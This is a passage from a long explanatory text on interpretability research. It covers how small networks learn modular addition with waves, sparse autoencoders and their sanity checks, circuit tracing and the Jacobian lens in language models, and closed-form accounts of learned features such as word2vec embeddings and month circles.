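With one frequency, the correct answer leads by only 0.38. Adding a second increases the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. With p = 113, the lead from a single frequency is almost zero. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but −0.990 at frequency 35. The network in Nanda's main experiment added the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

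The identities require multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b, and attention makes this possible. Suppose a head puts a weight of ½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) on the first number and the rest on the second, and the values it averages are cos(wa) and cos(wb). The average is

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²

and expanding the square gives the product cos(wa)cos(wb). Two of the four heads produce products in roughly this way. The other two make the original waves stronger.

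### Testing the explanation

People who look for waves in a network may find them even if the network doesn't use them, so Nanda's team changed the network and measured the effect on its loss. Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas in sines and cosines | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
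| Replace all the scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the sum | 5.27 |

The improvements in the middle rows matter little in practice, because the network gives the correct answer a probability above 99.9999 per cent in all of them. The most informative result is in the last row, where removing ten of the 512 directions makes the network worse than guessing. The fourth row is also striking, because a formula with only five fitted numbers replaces the scores for all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c.

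The weights also match the identities in detail. The first identity requires the two products to have equal and opposite coefficients, and at frequency 14 the measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6. The match is imperfect, since the five cosines explain 95 per cent of the variation in the scores and 79 neurons did not fit a single-frequency formula well. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks.

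### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda's team knew the algorithm, they could look for it at earlier points in training. At each point, they calculated the loss using only the five frequencies, then calculated it on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. Removing these few frequencies should raise the loss if the network relies on the algorithm, but should have little effect if it has only memorised the pairs.

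For the first 1,400 steps, removing the frequencies made little difference to the loss. From then until about step 9,400, the loss without them rose steadily, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. The network was gradually coming to rely on the algorithm while its answers to new sums were still wrong. Between about steps 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. The test loss dropped and accuracy suddenly jumped only at this last stage.

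These measurements used frequencies identified after training. Nanda's team could not predict when a network would grok, and wanted measures that would work on other tasks. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that does not involve waves. It compares the direction of an input with the direction in which the sum of the network's outputs changes fastest. In a one-layer Transformer learning modular addition, these directions became more closely aligned as the network generalised. The paper also reports that a training penalty encouraging a stronger form of this alignment makes grokking considerably faster.

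### The clock and the pizza

Other networks use the same circles differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers on addition modulo 59. They called Nanda's algorithm the clock. When they fixed the attention weights so that every token counted equally, the network could no longer use attention to multiply, but it still learned to add, with an algorithm they called the pizza.

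The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line from 2 to 8. Every sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. To treat the two ends of a line alike, the network takes an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

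The two algorithms give different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is small when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On the clock face, the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 is the centre, though the pairs add up to 8 and 10. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that pairs opposite on one are not opposite on another. With all but one circle removed, Zhong's pizza network got 33 per cent of sums right. With three circles it got 91 per cent right, while the clock network got all of them right.

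For each circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores. The clock formula, which describes a different algorithm, explained about 75 per cent. A formula can therefore fit a network fairly well without describing the algorithm the network uses.

Zhong's team then varied how much of the normal attention the network kept. With more attention, networks switched from the pizza to the clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in clear circles, and the proportion was about 12 per cent or less with two to four layers. Some arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong's team did not work out how those networks add. The test for circles was strict, so some of the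 other networks may have used imperfect circles. Still, Nanda's team had reported that every network they trained with weight decay used some version of the same algorithm if it generalised. This clearly doesn't hold for all small Transformers.

### Why training finds waves

Training often finds waves, although a table of all the sums would also solve the task. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) look for the reason in the network's margin. This is the smallest gap, across all pairs of numbers, between the score of the correct answer and the highest score of a wrong one. Doubling all the weights would increase the margin without improving the method, so they compare networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem shows that, as the penalty on large weights approaches zero, the networks with the lowest penalised loss have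 the largest possible margin.

They proved that each neuron in such a network uses a single frequency and that the network as a whole uses all of them. The proof applies to networks that train on every pair and have one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons, each of which squares its input instead of applying ReLU.

Neurons specialise in a single frequency because a neuron's contribution at each frequency is the product of the strengths of its weights for a, for b and for the answer. If a neuron splits its squared weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 of what it would be at a single frequency, and the product falls to 0.35. The two frequencies together then contribute 0.71 as much as one would have.

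The network as a whole, by contrast, gives the correct answer a larger lead when it uses more frequencies. Under the proof's measure of weight size, the total strength of all the waves is fixed. In the example with p = 7, a total strength of 3 gives a lead of 1.1 if it all goes to one frequency, 2.4 if two share it equally, and 3.5 if all three do.

Networks that Morwani's team trained under these conditions came close to the predicted margin. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay, each neuron used one frequency almost exclusively. But the theorem does not fully describe Nanda's Transformers, which used three to five of the 56 available frequencies rather than all of them. It also describes the best solution without showing how gradient descent reaches it.

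*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies how two-layer networks change during training when their weights start very small. At first, each neuron affects the output so little that the neurons do not influence one another. Each turns towards the direction that best matches the remaining error, and grows slowly. In a network that squares its inputs, a neuron's growth rate is proportional to the strength of this match times the square of the neuron's current size, so a small advantage becomes a large one.

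Suppose two neurons start at size 0.01, and the first matches the error twice as well as the second. When the first reaches size 1, the second has only reached 0.02. The loss then drops as the first neuron takes effect, and the other neurons turn towards the error that remains. For modular addition, Kunin's team found that such a network learns its frequencies one after another, starting with those that have the largest Fourier coefficients. Their method is an approximation. They proved that it becomes exact for one simple kind of linear network as the starting weights approach zero, but there is no general proof yet.

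*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the later stages, in which weight decay removes leftover noise and sharpens the waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that it is still not fully clear why training on these data produces waves. It objects that an earlier analysis assumed the waves by writing the weights as sums of them, and tries instead to derive them from statistics of the training pairs. Attention doesn't explain the waves, since *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that networks without it also grok, and a kernel method can learn the same task without backpropagation.

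### From sums to language

GPT-3 has more than 700,000 times as many parameters as Nanda's network, which learned from only about 3,800 sums. Gradient descent can therefore find a general and nearly exact algorithm without scale, and people can read that algorithm from the weights. But reading it took a lot of manual work, even though mathematicians already knew how to turn modular addition into rotation, which let Nanda's team recognise the identities when they saw periodic patterns. Nobody has a comparable formula for summarising a news story, so it is much harder to know what to look for in a language model.

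Grokking may also be less common in language models, which train on most of their text only once. When Nanda's team trained a network on new five-digit sums at every step, training and test loss fell together. The loss still fell in several distinct drops as the network learned different digits of the answer. The same kind of network grokked when it had only 700 sums to train on.

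## Interpretable structure in large language models

A good description of what a network computes meets three conditions. It is much shorter than the list of weights, because the weights predict everything the network does without explaining it. It predicts what the network does on inputs that researchers didn't use to find the description. And when researchers change the part of the network it describes, the output changes as the description implies. The description of modular addition as rotation meets all three conditions. Researchers have also described many pieces of structure in language models, but most of these descriptions meet the conditions only in part.

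### Induction heads

Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace", and the token "Ada" appears again several sentences later. Two attention heads in different layers can together predict "Lovelace". The earlier head moves information one position forward, so the vector at "Lovelace" records that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the query of the later head, called an induction head, matches the key of any token that follows an "Ada". The induction head therefore attends to "Lovelace" and raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next token.

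In 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described these heads in two-layer Transformers without feed-forward layers. The description takes a few sentences, and it correctly predicts that the heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, which the model can't have memorised. When Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic removed the heads from small models of this kind in 2022, the models became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. For larger models, their evidence was mostly that the heads form early in training, just when the models suddenly get better at using earlier text.

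### Sparse autoencoders

An induction head does something that people can recognise by looking at where it attends. Features are harder to find if they are in superposition, because each one is spread over many numbers and overlaps with others. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It turns a model's internal vector x into a long list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x by adding up directions:

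x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the strengths, to reduce

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The strengths can't be negative, and the directions have length 1. The second term is a penalty that favours explaining each vector with few features.

In the plane that stores three features 120 degrees apart, the penalty favours the true directions. Suppose one feature is active at a time, at strength 1. An autoencoder with those three directions rebuilds every vector exactly, with a total strength of 1. An autoencoder with the directions up, down, left and right also rebuilds every vector exactly, but its penalty is larger because two of the features need 0.5 of one direction and 0.87 of another, a total of 1.37.

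Researchers hope the same thing happens in a real model, where nobody knows the true directions. Work on language models grew rapidly in 2023 with papers such as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Early features found in small Transformers included ones for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and developers later trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

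Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, list four common ways to check the result:

- Reconstruction: how much of the variation in the model's vectors the autoencoder reproduces.
- Description: a language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of it. Another copy of the model sees the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and has to pick them out.
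- Probing: whether a single feature can tell, for example, positive reviews from negative ones.
- Editing: whether replacing some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French.

By the first condition, an autoencoder is a poor description of a whole model. Each autoencoder that Korznikov's team trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, had 73,728 directions for vectors of 2,304 numbers, or about 340 million numbers for one layer. Autoencoders for all 26 layers would need 8.8 billion numbers, more than three times as many as the model itself has. An autoencoder does shorten the description of a single input, because about 160 labelled features can replace 2,304 meaningless numbers.

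### Features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the features of the random copies got description scores close to those of the trained models, even though a Transformer with random weights has learned nothing and so shouldn't yield meaningful features. The gap in scores was clear in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones.

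The description scores do measure something, because they fell almost to chance in a control where Heap's team gave the trained model a fresh random vector every time a token occurred, so that "Paris" never had the same vector twice. A random network with ordinary embeddings still turns the same token into similar vectors each time. A feature can therefore respond only to "Paris", and "the word Paris" describes it accurately. This structure comes from the text and passes through the random weights.

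Heap and colleagues also measured whether each feature responds to one token or to many. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random copies, features responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. The trained models therefore seem to contain something the random copies lack. Heap and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that a high average description score doesn't show it.

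Korznikov's team randomised the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In one version, they started each direction at random and let it move only slightly, keeping its cosine with the starting direction at 0.8 or above. Descriptions of these features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, and editing worked about equally well.

This version still leaves plenty of room for learning, because a direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and also a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to it. For comparison, two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov's team fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, but the fixed random directions matched the trained ones on probing, at 0.70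 each. With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation. Three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the fourth found 43 per cent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

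Another problem is that the features an autoencoder finds depend on its random starting weights, as Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in their 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The language model is the same each time, so the differences can't come from it. They are possible because several sets of directions can rebuild the same vectors about equally well. One autoencoder might have a single feature for Texas, while another might have separate features for its laws and its cities. Both could be useful, but then neither gives a definitive list of what the model represents.

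### Tracing an answer through a model

Even a perfect list of features wouldn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. For that, researchers need to know how features affect one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for this at Anthropic:

1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones.
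2. For a particular prompt, they replace the feed-forward layers with these features. They hold the attention weights at the values the model computed, and add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. The input to each feature is now a plain sum. If the feature "Texas" has strength 3 and its connection to "say Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 1.5.
4. They remove the features and connections that hardly affect the output. The remaining network is called an attribution graph.

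The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out the state and then its capital. The graph contained both kinds of route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to activate "say Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

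Since a graph describes the substitute network, Lindsey's team tested it by changing the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it continue with something that wasn't a capital. When the team replaced the Texas features with the California features from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, so the model does use the intermediate step.

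This case meets all three conditions, but it covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes, and write that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The corrections in step 2 also matter, because the features alone reproduce the model imperfectly. With 30 million features, the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku still had a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent. A transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5 per cent, but when its features replaced that model's feed-forward layers without corrections, the most likely next token matched the original on only half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because Ameisen's team had left out those on which the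 model was very confident. The corrections make the output match exactly, but nobody can interpret them, so the match is no evidence that the features work as the real model does. When Ameisen's team changed a feature in both networks, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew over further layers.

The graphs also show what information attention moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to those tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns.

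Addition is a good test because people know what to look for. For 36 + 59, Ameisen's team found that one set of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku detected the final digits 6 and 9 and raised the scores of answers ending in 5. Another set narrowed down the rough size of the answer. Together they picked out 95. Almost no feature represented the full answer until the last layers. At about the same time, Kantamneni and Tegmark found waves in language models' vectors for numbers and an algorithm like the clock. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts largely fit together, but some of their features, such as one for sums beginning with 9, can't be described simply in terms of waves. Researchers can therefore outline how a large model adds, but they haven't found an exact formula like the one Nanda's team found in a small model.

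### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published a way to read intermediate steps without training a dictionary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which gets its directions from the model itself. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change to the residual stream affects the final vectors at that position and later ones. They averaged these slopes over many positions in a thousand texts, which gave a matrix J for the layer. The lens then turns any vector h at that layer into a list of tokens:

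softmax(W · normalise(J h))

where W is the matrix the model normally uses at the end to give every token a score. The tokens at the top are the words that h would, on average over many contexts, make the model more likely to say at some point.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and in its middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the vectors and changed nothing else, the answer became "6". Across 50 such prompts with random replacements, the swap produced the expected answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

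Exchanging the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answer, "8". This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed the number, and that the effect doesn't arise simply because the "spider" direction contains some "8".

The researchers also tested whether these directions matter more than others. They found the model's vector for each intermediate concept by a different method, averaging over prompts that imply the concept, and split it into two parts. The first, a combination of 25 lens directions, accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. Swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped it from affecting the lens directions later in the model.

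Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that removing the most active lens directions reduced multi-step reasoning to almost zero, while the model still wrote fluently. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while the model read a Spanish passage had a similarly selective effect. The model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish when asked to.

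The lens does well on intervention and its descriptions are short, but it covers little of the model. Combinations of lens directions never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activations, and each direction stands for a single token, though many concepts need several tokens. The company that made the models ran nearly all of these tests. The code is public, and *J-Space*, a Hugging Face tutorial, reproduces a small example on an open model, but it falls far short of independently repeating the main experiments.

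### Fractured representations

A deeper objection is that gradient descent may produce networks that give the right outputs but are badly organised inside. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues argued this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), using networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing among random variations. Each picture comes from a small network that computes the colour of a point from its coordinates. Kumar's team trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

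The copies looked almost identical to the originals, but the networks behaved differently when the team changed single weights. In the network bred to draw a skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted several unrelated parts of the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representations fractured, because the network computes one thing (such as the symmetry of a face) several times in separate pieces, and entangled, because unrelated things share the same weights. They suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at generalising and at learning new things.

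Results from a network trained to reproduce one picture are at most suggestive about language models. Such a network does not have to generalise to new examples, so nothing in its training favours drawing both halves of a face by the same rule. By contrast, gradient descent found a compact rule for modular addition once training penalised memorising more than using the rule.

Interventions on language models give some direct evidence. A fractured model would store France separately for questions about its capital, language and continent, so changing one copy would leave the other answers unchanged. When the Anthropic researchers made the same swap of "France" for "China" in the model's representations on every prompt, all of these answers changed to match. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double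 strength. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The model may have separate copies of some concepts, or the lens may have the wrong direction for them.

Lindsey's team also found both patterns. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that respond to the same concept in different languages, and it reuses its addition features in text that isn't obviously about arithmetic. But on almost every prompt they studied, the model also ran several different mechanisms in parallel, like the two routes from Dallas to Austin. So language models are only partly fractured, though they have many shortcuts and much duplicated work.

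### Do separately trained networks share structure?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, even if they differ in architecture, training data or type of input. As evidence, Huh and colleagues reported that representations became more alike as models became more capable, including between models of images and models of text. If different networks organise the same inputs in similar ways, that structure is unlikely to be an accident of each network's training.

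Each network has its own coordinates, so researchers compare two networks by the relations between inputs rather than by matching their vectors number by number. One measure counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Another, CKA, compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs.

Some of these measures rise with size even when the networks have no real similarity. If two unrelated networks assign random vectors to the same 1,000 inputs, the simplest version of CKA will be about 0.09 when the vectors have 100 dimensions and about 0.80 when they have 4,000. This happens because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, and two tables of near-zero similarities look alike. Deeper networks also give researchers who look for the best match among all pairs of layers more chances to find a high score.

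*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores obtained after shuffling the pairing of inputs between the networks. After the correction, the convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained and still increased with scale. The correction would be expected to affect neighbour agreement less, because two random lists of 10 neighbours out of 1,000 inputs share about 1 per cent of their entries whatever the number of dimensions.

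The surviving claim is weaker than the original. Two networks may both place a photograph of a beagle next to one of a foxhound but differ in how close together they place them, or in how far they place dogs from bridges. Gröger and colleagues found that even the distances between close neighbours did not match across networks in the way that the choice of neighbours did.

Two networks that read the same text might agree simply because even random weights preserve some of the structure in their inputs, as Heap's experiments showed. That can't explain why a model of images and a model of text agree, because a photograph of a beagle and the word "beagle" have nothing in common as raw data. But they have the same subject, so the common structure most likely comes from the world as people photograph and describe it. People's choices about which things to photograph and write about together probably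 contribute too.

If that is right, scale and structure are compatible explanations of why deep learning works. The structure would come from the data, and scale would let a network recover more of it. Lindsey's team saw a hint of this when they found that features that work across languages were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model from the same company. A correlation with size can't prove that the structure comes from the data. A more direct test is to try to calculate some of a network's features from the data without training the network, which should be possible if the data determine what it learns.

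## Learned features that can be computed directly from data

For a few kinds of network, researchers can use formulas to calculate much of what training produces from counts in the training data. Such a formula can explain a trained network by predicting its weights or outputs, and it can replace training if it gives an equally good model without gradient descent. In the toy problem, w = 1.6 did both. For larger models, a formula often does only one. It may match the weights only while the network is still nearly useless, or it may take more computation than the training it would replace.

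### Word embeddings as a factorised table

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec in 2013 to learn word embeddings. For each pair of words that occur near each other in text, training raises the dot product of their vectors and lowers the dot products for k randomly drawn pairs.

In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out what these dot products tend towards. Suppose two words occur near each other A times, and would do so B times by chance. They then turn up about kB times among the random pairs, and their share of the loss is

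A ln(1 + e^(−x)) + kB ln(1 + e^x)

where x is their dot product. Setting the slope to zero gives

x = ln(A/B) − ln k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is 1.39 for two words that occur together four times as often as chance would predict, and zero for unrelated words. So word2vec approximately factorises a table of PMI values, and the counts alone determine the table. *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* (2015) uses the same derivation for embeddings of the points in a network. *Clinical Concept Embeddings Learned from Massive Sources of Multimodal Medical Data* (2018) concludes that one can skip word2vec's training, set the table's negative entries to zero, and factorise it directly.

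But Levy and Goldberg's proof assumes the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words, as *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out. Real embeddings have a few hundred dimensions for many thousands of words, so they can only approximate the table. The proof doesn't determine which approximation training finds, though it isn't the one with the smallest squared error. Two words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, and a least-squares fit is dominated by pairs that rarely occur together.

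### Solving word2vec's training

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, avoided this problem by approximating the loss instead of its solution. When x is small, ln(1 + e^(−x)) is close to 0.69 − x/2 + x²/8. They used this simpler loss and weighted it so that every pair of words counts equally. Training then minimises the squared difference between the dot products and a target table

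M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

where P_ij is how often words i and j occur together and P_i P_j is how often they would by chance. For words that occur together about as often as chance, M is close to the PMI. For words that never do, it is −2 instead of minus infinity.

Suppose a text has only four words, and these are the counts for 160 pairs of nearby words:

| | Paris | France | Tokyo | Japan |
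|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paris** | 18 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| **France** | 12 | 18 | 4 | 6 |
| **Tokyo** | 6 | 4 | 18 | 12 |
| **Japan** | 4 | 6 | 12 | 18 |

Chance would put 10 in every cell. The target for Paris and France is therefore (12 − 10)/11 = 0.18, and for Paris and Japan it is (4 − 10)/7 = −0.86. The target table has two strong positive eigenvectors. One has eigenvalue 2.11 and contrasts the French words with the Japanese ones. The other has eigenvalue 0.75 and contrasts cities with countries. Multiplying each by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the best two-dimensional embeddings:

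Paris (0.73, 0.43), France (0.73, −0.43), Tokyo (−0.73, 0.43), Japan (−0.73, −0.43)

Paris minus France plus Japan is exactly Tokyo, although nothing in the calculation refers to analogies.

A formula also describes the path of training. If the weights start small, the network learns one eigenvector at a time, in the same S-shaped curves as a deep linear network, but the inputs don't need to be whitened. It is halfway through learning an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ at time (1/λ) ln(λ/s), where s is the squared size of the starting weights along that eigenvector. With s = 0.0001, the halfway time is 4.7 for the contrast between France and Japan and 11.9 for the contrast between cities and countries. At time 8 the first contrast is complete, but the gap between Paris and France is less than a quarter of its final size. Karkada and colleagues derived this for random starting weights without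 a fully rigorous proof. The order also depends on the loss. In a simplified model of next-token prediction, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reweights a squared loss so that the model learns all the patterns at the same time.

To test the formula, Karkada's team used two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and embeddings of 200 numbers:

| Method | Analogies completed | Word similarity (MEN) | Word similarity (WordSim353) |
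|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Descent on the simplified loss | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Direct factorisation of M | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Direct factorisation of PMI, negatives set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Direct factorisation of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Building and factorising M took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, which was often faster than training. The formula can replace training, though the result scores slightly lower on analogies, by less than two percentage points. It also explains the trained model, since the directions word2vec learned were close to the eigenvectors of M. The first three correspond to biography, government and geography. By the hundredth, the nearest words ("doctor", "bar", "oregon") have nothing obvious in common.

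The same calculation shows where analogies come from. The difference between "went" and "going" depends mostly on a few eigenvectors, some of them related to history or change over time. Adding dimensions to the embeddings at first captures more of this signal, but later adds mostly noise.

But word2vec has no nonlinear layers and gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The solution also assumes that a word has the same vector whether it is the centre word or the context word in a pair. Karkada's team didn't test the solution at the largest scales or against other embedding methods.

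### Why months form a circle

Language models represent the months as points on a circle, and years of history as points along an open curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting words is enough to produce a circle. A model might still have developed the circle for arithmetic, as Nanda's network did, since it is convenient for working out what comes five months after November.

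They start from a regularity in text: how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Suppose the target table M has 1 for each month with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring months and 0 for the rest. Give month i the number cos(30° × i), a wave that goes round once a year. Multiplying the table by this wave gives, for each month,

cos(30°i) + 0.5 cos(30°(i − 1)) + 0.5 cos(30°(i + 1)) = (1 + cos 30°) cos(30°i)

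which is the same wave, 1.87 times as large. The wave is therefore an eigenvector. The matching sine wave is another with the same eigenvalue, and plotting one against the other puts the twelve months on a circle in the right order. Waves that go round twice a year have an eigenvalue of only 1.5, so they matter less.

In Wikipedia, the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. The size of the wave that goes round n times a year is then proportional to

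√(2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²))

where σ is how slowly the association decays, measured in half-years. If σ = 1, the second wave is about half as large as the first and the third just over a third. These faster waves put ripples in the circle, which people had already noticed in language models.

Years don't wrap around, so the same calculation gives an open curve. The calculation also explains why a weighted sum of a model's activations can recover the date of an event. A sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, and the squared error of the date roughly halves when the number of waves doubles. For the 48 contiguous US states, the association depends on distance in two dimensions. The states are unevenly spaced, so the waves have no exact formula, but solving for them numerically gives slow variations across the map that resemble those in trained models.

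These predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model, with σ as the only free parameter for the curves. Surprisingly, when Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months occurring together, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words still put the months in a circle in the correct order. They left out "May" because it is also an ordinary verb. Many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" and "beach" more with "August". A handful of such words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

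For language models, then, the theory explains a feature but doesn't replace the training that produces it. It also leaves out context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months' representations becomes more circular from layer to layer, which a table of pair counts can't explain.

### The first steps of a Transformer

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the weights of a Transformer early in training. The model has attention, position encoding and a residual stream, but no feed-forward layers. Each token has its own coordinate instead of a compressed embedding, so every entry of a weight matrix links one token to another.

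If the weights start near zero, the model gives all V tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. The first step of descent therefore moves the output matrix in proportion to the difference between the real frequencies and equal ones:

B_ij = P(i) × [P(j | i) − 1/V]

where P(j | i) is how often token j comes straight after token i. After s steps with learning rate η, the output matrix is approximately sηB. The value matrices can affect the loss only through the output matrix, so they hardly move until it has grown. Their size is about (sη)²/2 times another table of corpus statistics. Attention has to wait for both, and grows roughly as (sη)⁴/8. Doubling the number of steps thus doubles the output weights, quadruples the value weights and multiplies the attention weights by about 16. These are leading terms, meaning the largest terms in an expansion whose smaller terms the formula ignores.

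Three statistics of the text make up all the formulas:

- **Bigrams**, the table B, which links "red" to "ball" and "truck".
- **Interchangeability**, BᵀB, which links tokens that tend to follow the same words, such as "happy" and "sad".
- **Context**, which measures how often one token appears anywhere earlier in the text than another, and links "fish" to "pond" and "lake".

The value matrices combine bigrams with context. The attention weights combine all three, so that a token attends to earlier tokens that help predict what comes next. The formulas are the same in every layer, which suggests that layers start out alike and specialise later.

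The theorem's conditions hold for only five training steps in the three-layer model that Im's team tested, with texts of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005. In practice, the predicted weights stayed close to the actual ones for much longer. When the team trained the model on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, the cosine similarity between the two never fell below 0.998 over 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times higher, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

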